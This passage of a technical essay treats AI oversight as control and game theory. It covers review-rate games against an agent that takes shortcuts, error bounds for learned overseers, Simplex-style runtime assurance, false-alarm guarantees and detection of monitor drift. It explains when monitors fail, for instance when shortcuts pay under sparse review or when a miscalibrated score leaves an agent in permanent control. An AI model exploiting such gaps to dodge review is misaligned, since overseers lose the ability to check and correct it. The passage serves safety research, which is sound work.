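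The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, the overseer reviews 20% of tasks at random, so a shortcut is worth an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 to the agent, the same as careful work. The agent takes shortcuts in 10% of tasks, so the expected loss without a review is 0.1 × 20 = 2, the same as the loss from a review. The overseer therefore loses an average of 2 per task.

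For games in which both players make costly interventions over time, Aïd, Basei and colleagues (2016), in *Nonzero-sum stochastic differential games with impulse controls*, proved a verification theorem. A system of linked quasi-variational inequalities replaces the single condition. Let $V_i$ be player *i*'s expected cost and $\mathcal{M}_i$ that player's intervention operator. Written for costs, the conditions on each player are:

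- Intervening never lowers the player's cost, so $\mathcal{M}_iV_i\ge V_i$ at every state.
- Where the other player waits, the old condition holds: $\min\{f_i+\mathcal{L}V_i-\rho_iV_i,\;\mathcal{M}_iV_i-V_i\}=0$.
- Where the other player intervenes, $V_i$ equals the player's own cost at the state to which that intervention leads.

The last condition is new, and it links the two problems because each player's costs now depend on where the other intervenes. Smooth fit still applies at the threshold a player chooses, but that player's cost may have a corner at the other player's threshold.

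Candidates that meet these conditions, along with some regularity requirements, are the players' costs at a Nash equilibrium. This conclusion is weaker than that of the single-player theorem, which identifies the unique value function and an optimal rule. A game can have many equilibria, and Aïd and colleagues found a family of them in an example with a single state variable driven by Brownian motion. An overseer could therefore verify a threshold that turns out to be a poor choice, because it is a best response only if the agent plays its part of the same equilibrium.

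Campi and De Santis (2019), in *Nonzero-sum stochastic differential games between an impulse controller and a stopper*, studied a game that more closely resembles a permanent shutdown. One player can push the state up or down at a cost, and the other can end the game. They found two types of equilibrium, both with thresholds. In one, the players intervene at different times. In the other, the first player moves the state to a point where the second chooses to end the game. If the first player were an agent and the second its overseer, the agent in this second type of equilibrium would in effect decide when its own run ended.

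The problem of multiple equilibria is less serious in a *zero-sum* game, where one player gains exactly what the other loses. Mguni (2024), in *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs*, proves that such a game has a single value when every action by either player has some minimum cost. The Bellman step now has two layers:

$$Tv=\min\big\{\max\{\mathcal{M}_1v,\;\text{value of waiting}\},\;\mathcal{M}_2v\big\}.$$

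Player 1 wants *v* to be high and acts where acting is better than waiting. Player 2 wants *v* to be low. If both act at once, only Player 2's action counts, which fits an overseer who can override the agent. Repeating the step leads to the value of the game. An overseer who plays the equilibrium strategy loses no more than this value, whatever the agent does.

Mguni also gives a Q-learning method for players who don't know the game. It chooses both players' moves from one table, so it trains an overseer against a simulated opponent rather than a real agent. Its update has the same flaw as LICRA's when outcomes are random.

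A zero-sum model guards against the worst case, but few agents would gain exactly what their overseers lose. In the review example, an overseer who assumed the agent wanted to cause as much loss as possible would review every task, at a cost of 2 each. The overseer can do much better by publicly committing to review each task with a probability slightly above 20%. Working carefully is then always the agent's best choice, and the average cost falls to about 0.4 per task. The commitment has to be binding, because once the agent is careful, the overseer would save money by skipping the reviews.

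To commit to a review rate, the overseer also needs to know what the agent gains from a shortcut. If the gain is 2 instead of 1, the overseer must review more than a third of tasks to deter shortcuts. At a review rate of 21%, the agent would take a shortcut every time, and the overseer would lose about 16 per task. Reviewing 40% of tasks would deter the agent in both cases, and the overseer would lose 0.8 per task. An overseer who is unsure of the agent's incentives should therefore review many more tasks than the calculated minimum.

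## What do the theorems guarantee for a learned overseer?

Under a verification theorem, a rule is optimal if a candidate value function meets a list of conditions. An overseer trained from data can't meet most of them, because it has estimates where the theorem requires exact knowledge. Some weaker guarantees still hold, such as limits on how much loss an error can cause or on how often an alarm is false, but each has its own assumptions and drawbacks.

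Even when every condition holds, "optimal" means only that the rule has the lowest expected cost in the model, so harms left out of the costs don't affect it. In the two-threshold illustration, the optimal rule lets the agent do $2.80 of harm per hour, and if a handoff cost more than $41.67, the optimal rule would be never to take over.

### What a trained overseer has instead

| The theorem requires | A trained overseer has | What is lost |
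|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Estimates from past runs or a simulator | The rule is best for the estimated agent, not the real one |
| Known costs | Rough prices for human time, handoffs and harm | The thresholds are in the wrong place |
| An observed state | A score computed from logs | The rule can't respond to what the score misses |
| An exact value function | A neural network with an unknown error | The proof of optimality no longer applies |
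| An admissible rule | A rule that ordinary software can restrict | Nothing, if the software limits handoffs |

Estimates of the dynamics can go out of date when a developer updates the model behind the agent. Some costs are easy to measure, such as the minutes a person needs to read a log, but the cost of a rare disaster is mostly guesswork.

The theorem still holds when the overseer replaces a hidden state with its belief about that state, provided it updates the belief with the right probabilities. A learned score usually isn't such a belief. Two runs with the same score may have different prospects, in which case the score is not a complete state.

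An exact value function is the hardest requirement to meet, but the proof still works with small errors. Suppose a candidate value function meets the switching conditions exactly, but its waiting equation is off by up to δ dollars per hour. Each half of the proof then adds an error of at most δ/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate, so the candidate's rule costs at most 2δ/ρ more than the best rule, which is equivalent to 2δ per hour. If δ is five cents, the rule loses at most ten cents per hour compared with the best rule.

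δ is hard to establish because it has to hold at every state. With one or two state variables, a researcher can check a fine grid of states. Yan and colleagues made this kind of check on the network behind their simulated agent's recommendations. The network's only inputs are the time and the project's quality, and its root-mean-square error was about 0.0005. That figure is an average, so the error at some states may be larger. For coding sessions, nobody can check every possible log.

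Admissibility, which requires finitely many handoffs in any finite time, is easy to enforce whatever the network computes. If the human must keep control for at least ten minutes after each takeover, there can be only about twelve handoffs per hour. The delay should apply only to hand-backs, so it never prevents a takeover.

### Which errors matter most

In the illustration, handoffs and time under the wrong party's control together add $0.90 per hour at the best thresholds. If the gap between the thresholds is *r* times the best gap, this cost of supervision is multiplied by

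$$\frac{r^2+2/r}{3}.$$

The gap is proportional to the cube root of the handoff cost, so an overseer who overestimates that cost by a factor of two makes the gap 1.26 times as wide as it should be, which raises the cost of supervision by about 6%. Misjudging the variance by a factor of two has the same effect. The table shows this error and some others, with thresholds given in terms of the true harm rate.

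| Error | Human takes over at / hands back at | Total cost per hour | Agent's harm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 / 4 | $8.40 | $2.80 |
| Handoff cost judged half as large | 14.8 / 5.2 | $8.44 | $2.69 |
| Handoff cost judged twice as large | 17.6 / 2.4 | $8.45 | $2.98 |
| Score reads $2 low | 18 / 6 | $8.50 | $3.90 |
| Score reads $4 low | 20 / 8 | $8.80 | $5.20 |
| Score reads $5 low | Never takes over | $10.00 | $10.00 |

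A score that is $2 too low adds only ten cents to the total cost, but it raises the agent's harm by 39%. The total rises so little because the saving in human time offsets most of the extra harm. An overseer who values human time at $12 per hour instead of $10 makes exactly the same mistake.

The loss grows slowly as errors get larger, then jumps. If the score reads $5 low, its highest possible reading is 15, so it never reaches the takeover threshold of 16 and the agent stays in control permanently. If the score sticks at any reading between the thresholds, whoever is in control stays in control. Either way, the whole benefit of supervision, $1.60 per hour, is lost. An overseer who believed that a handoff cost $90 would also lose the whole benefit, because they would never make one. Believing that a handoff cost 90 cents would lead the overseer to make too many, at an extra cost of 46 cents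 per hour.

An overseer should therefore put more effort into testing whether the score still responds to trouble than into refining the estimate of the handoff cost.

### From value errors to bad decisions

Many learned overseers estimate the value of each option and choose the highest. Suppose the estimates of future value are wrong by at most ε at every state, and γ is the discount factor per step. The overseer may then overrate the option it chooses by γε and underrate the best one by γε, so a single decision loses at most 2γε. It can make the same mistake at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses gives

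$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $V^{\pi}$ the value of the overseer's rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this bound to Singh and Yee (1994). *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound for a family of objectives that take account of risk at each step.

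The bound weakens quickly as the horizon lengthens. If each step earns between 0 and 1, no rule can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. If the value estimates are wrong by 1% of that maximum, then with γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps, the rule loses at most 18% of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of about a hundred steps, the bound is 198%, which is uninformative because no rule can lose more than 100%. For an error of 1%, the bound exceeds 100% beyond about fifty steps, and many agents' tasks are longer than that.

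Errors in the overseer's model weaken the guarantee. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the bound to an overseer who plans with a model whose costs and transition probabilities are each off by up to α. If γ = 0.99, values range over 100 units and there are no other errors, the bound allows a loss of 10 units when α is only 0.001.

The bound also requires a limit on the error at the worst state, whereas training usually reduces the average error over the states the learner has visited. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about a rare situation that matters. The guarantee that Mguni and colleagues prove for weighted sums of features also concerns a kind of average error, so it can't simply be inserted into this formula.

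Actual losses are often much smaller than the bound allows. A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes the decision, and small errors change decisions only near a threshold, where the two options are almost equally good. This is why doubling the handoff cost made so little difference in the illustration. But the overseer can't assume its losses will be this small, because that depends on the particular problem.

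### Approximate memory and hidden errors

Yan and colleagues prove two theorems about their model of clustered errors. The overseer keeps running totals of past incidents, which use a sum of exponentials to approximate the true curve of how an incident's effect fades. One theorem shows that as this approximation improves, the best achievable score with it converges to the best achievable score with the true curve.

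The proof also implies that if ε is the total gap between the true and the fitted curves, the difference in scores is at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, so ε has to shrink by a factor of eight to halve the bound. The simulation does not test this bound, because its incident rates also come from a sum of 20 exponentials with the same fading rates that the overseer uses.

The other theorem concerns something the overseer can't see. In the simulation, the agent recommends how much work to do, and a hidden error *R* distorts the recommendation. The overseer sees the distorted recommendation, and only while the agent is in control. Let $\hat R$ be its estimate of the error. The theorem says that the best score with full information exceeds the best score without it by at most

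$$2L\int_0^T\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(R_t-\hat R_t)^2\big]}\;dt.$$

The square root is the typical size of the estimation error at time *t*. The constant *L* measures how strongly the hidden error can change the value of a decision. The factor of 2 appears, as in the value bound, because a wrong estimate can make the chosen option look better and the best option look worse.

As an invented example, if *L* is 1 and the typical estimation error is 0.1 throughout a run of eight units of time, the loss could reach 1.6 points. That is more than the 1.4 points by which Hawkes-PPO beat the human working alone. More training would remove only part of the loss, because some of the hidden error can't be worked out from the current observations.

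This second theorem assumes that the equations for the value function have a smooth solution, which Yan and colleagues do not prove. The assumption may not hold, because the running totals fade without any noise between incidents, which can give the value function corners.

Neither theorem covers the neural network's training. Yan and colleagues split the gap between the learned rule and the true optimum into three parts, due to approximate memory, hidden information and training, but they don't bound the training part. That part may not be small, because the policy they retrained for a doubled handoff fee did worse than the original policy would have done at that fee. Perfect training would have produced a policy at least as good as the original.

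### Planning for several models at once

A wrong model matters less if small errors in it are known to cause only small losses. Pradhan and Rathia (2025), in *Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control for Controlled Regime-Switching Diffusions with Incorrect Models*, prove such a result for systems that drift randomly and jump between regimes at rates the controller can influence. As a model approaches the true system, the loss from using the model's best rule on the true system shrinks to zero. If the model is accurate enough, a rule within ε of the best for the model is within 3ε of the best for the true system.

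The theorem gives no figure for how accurate a particular overseer's model has to be. It requires bounded costs and noise at every state. In at least some states, jumps between the regimes must also remain possible whatever the controller does. If the regimes are human and AI control, an overseer who can set the switching rate to zero, as in the model of Yan and colleagues, violates this condition.

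The overseer can list several models that might be true and choose the rule with the best worst-case result across them, as Hamadène and Zhang did for their power plant. *Robust feedback switching control* (2014) treats the general switching problem as a game against "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the model, generally without the controller knowing which. *Robust optimal stopping with regime switching* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves smooth fit and a verification theorem for worst-case stopping decisions.

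In the illustration, suppose the score may read up to $5 too low or too high. With the usual thresholds of 16 and 4, an error of $5 means that control never changes hands, which costs $10 per hour. The thresholds that minimize the worst-case cost are 15 and 5, which the score can still reach despite the error. They cost at most $9.05 per hour. If the score turns out to be accurate, they cost $8.43 per hour, three cents more than the usual thresholds.

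The guarantee can cost more than this. If the list of possible models included one in which the score carries no information, no rule could guarantee a cost below $10 per hour, and there would be no worst-case reason to use the score. If the list is too short, the true model may be missing from it, and the guarantee then fails. The theorem leaves the choice of list to the overseer's judgment.

### Guarantees about alarms

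Some statistical guarantees need no model of the agent. Sadhuka and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for E-valuator that holds for any monitor, good or bad, if the calibration runs and the new runs are independent and come from the same source. This limit does not restrict missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets it.

Sadhuka and colleagues point out that the overseer can limit missed failures instead by calibrating on failed runs rather than successful ones. A safety team usually wants this guarantee, but it requires many more runs. For a 5% limit, the method needs at least 116 failed runs for calibration instead of 116 successful ones. Collecting them takes about 2,300 runs if the agent fails once in twenty runs, and 116,000 if it fails once in a thousand. An alarm guaranteed to catch 95% of failures may also flag most of the successful runs.

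Acting on the alarms can lower accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, Sadhuka and colleagues used E-valuator to stop every run it flagged. This cut the agent's output by 16%, but overall accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

### A fallback that does not depend on the learned parts

Engineers of aircraft and robots have a different way to use a controller they can't verify, called *runtime assurance*. In its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, the unverified controller runs the system until a monitor detects that it is about to violate a safety limit, and then a simpler backup controller takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that with this design, engineers must verify the monitor, the switching logic and the backup instead of the main controller. Auto GCAS, for example, stops aircraft from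 flying into the ground, using a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup. The safety guarantee holds however badly the main controller behaves, so it could also cover a learned overseer.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose an agent is migrating a website's database, the site may be down for at most 30 minutes, and restoring the old version takes 10. The last safe moment to switch is after 20 minutes of downtime. If the monitor checks only every seven minutes, it has to switch at minute 14, because the next check, at minute 21, would be too late. As a result, it will cancel some migrations that would have finished in time.

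Control theorists call the states from which some policy can still avoid failure the *safe set*. They find it with *reachability analysis*. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from failure at state *s*, negative once the failure has happened. The safety value of a state is

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

the closest the system comes to failure under the policy π that keeps it furthest away. The safe set contains the states where *V* is at least zero. This differs from the value functions in switching theory because it depends on the worst moment instead of the total cost, and the cost of intervening does not appear. The overseer leaves the agent alone as long as its next action stays inside the safe set, and replaces any action that would leave it.

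In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language-model agents that drive a simulated car, shop online or advise a driver. They argue that a safeguard needs a recovery policy as well as an alarm, because an agent that refuses to act instead of steering towards safety can cause a crash. But they learned both the safety value and the recovery policy by trial and error, so neither is verified. Their equation also averages over what may happen next. If an action has a 90% chance of ending 1 unit from failure and a 10% chance of ending 5 units past it, the average is 0.4 units from failure, so the action looks safe.

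*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the backup can be unverified if the system checks its commands while running. In one case study, simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks must reliably predict what a command will do, which is easier for a command to an aircraft than for one typed into a company's servers.

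In the original Simplex design, the backup also keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a single false alarm ends the agent's work. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the main controller and retrain it.

For software agents, the closest equivalent so far is a fixed program that checks each action against written rules. *Soteria* (2026) describes one that examines every proposed tool call together with all earlier ones and blocks it if it would violate a formal specification. The guarantee covers only what the specification states, and rules that are too general interfere with harmless work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an analysis in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless agent runs.

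A language model is a poor substitute for such a program if it cannot check what it is judging. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. An ordinary program could decide every case from the rules of the task. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports the same problem with a newer system. Its monitor at first asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated, and of the model's 118 vetoes, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. The question was replaced with code that checks whether the main figures in the answer appear anywhere in the agent's tool results.

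Most overseers in the earlier experiments hand control to a human or a stronger model, and nobody has verified either as a backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic systems as not yet feasible and recommends limiting the authority of the learned part instead.

### When the monitor itself changes

Every calibrated threshold depends on the monitor continuing to score the same way. But many monitors are language models run by another company, which can change them without notice. If the scores then fall, the overseer can't tell whether the agent has become worse or the monitor has become stricter.

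Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with a fixed set of *anchors*, old examples that people have already rated. The monitor rescores one of them at regular intervals. The examples and their human ratings never change, so a shift in these scores can only come from the monitor. Li runs one e-value test on the anchors and another on new work. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set period after the other alarm, Li concludes that the monitor has changed.

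Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, with 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five new items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. It never attributed the change to the system under test. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs on the answers and in all 120 on the summaries. When nothing had changed, a common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on the latest scores, raised false alarms in 75% of runs on the answers.

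The method costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, and people have to rate the anchors first. Using fewer anchors is risky. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 items, the test detected the change of model in only 4 of 60 runs. Under a harsher simulated change, it attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

Detection is also slow for an overseer of agents. The change of model took about 500 items to detect, and until then every threshold is applied to scores on the wrong scale. The new model was more lenient by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the illustration's $20 scale, a shift of 0.07 would make the score $1.40 too low and add about five cents per hour to the total cost. The stricter prompt moved one rating by 0.23, or $4.60. With a shift that large, the risk score would never fall to the hand-back threshold of 4, and the human would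 keep control permanently.

Anchors also can't show that the monitor is accurate on new kinds of work. If a team moves its coding agent from web pages to payment systems, the monitor may score the old examples exactly as before and still misjudge the new tasks. Samani and Atkeson likewise note that any test of reliability holds only for inputs like those tested. The team would have to rate some of the new work by hand and recalibrate the thresholds.
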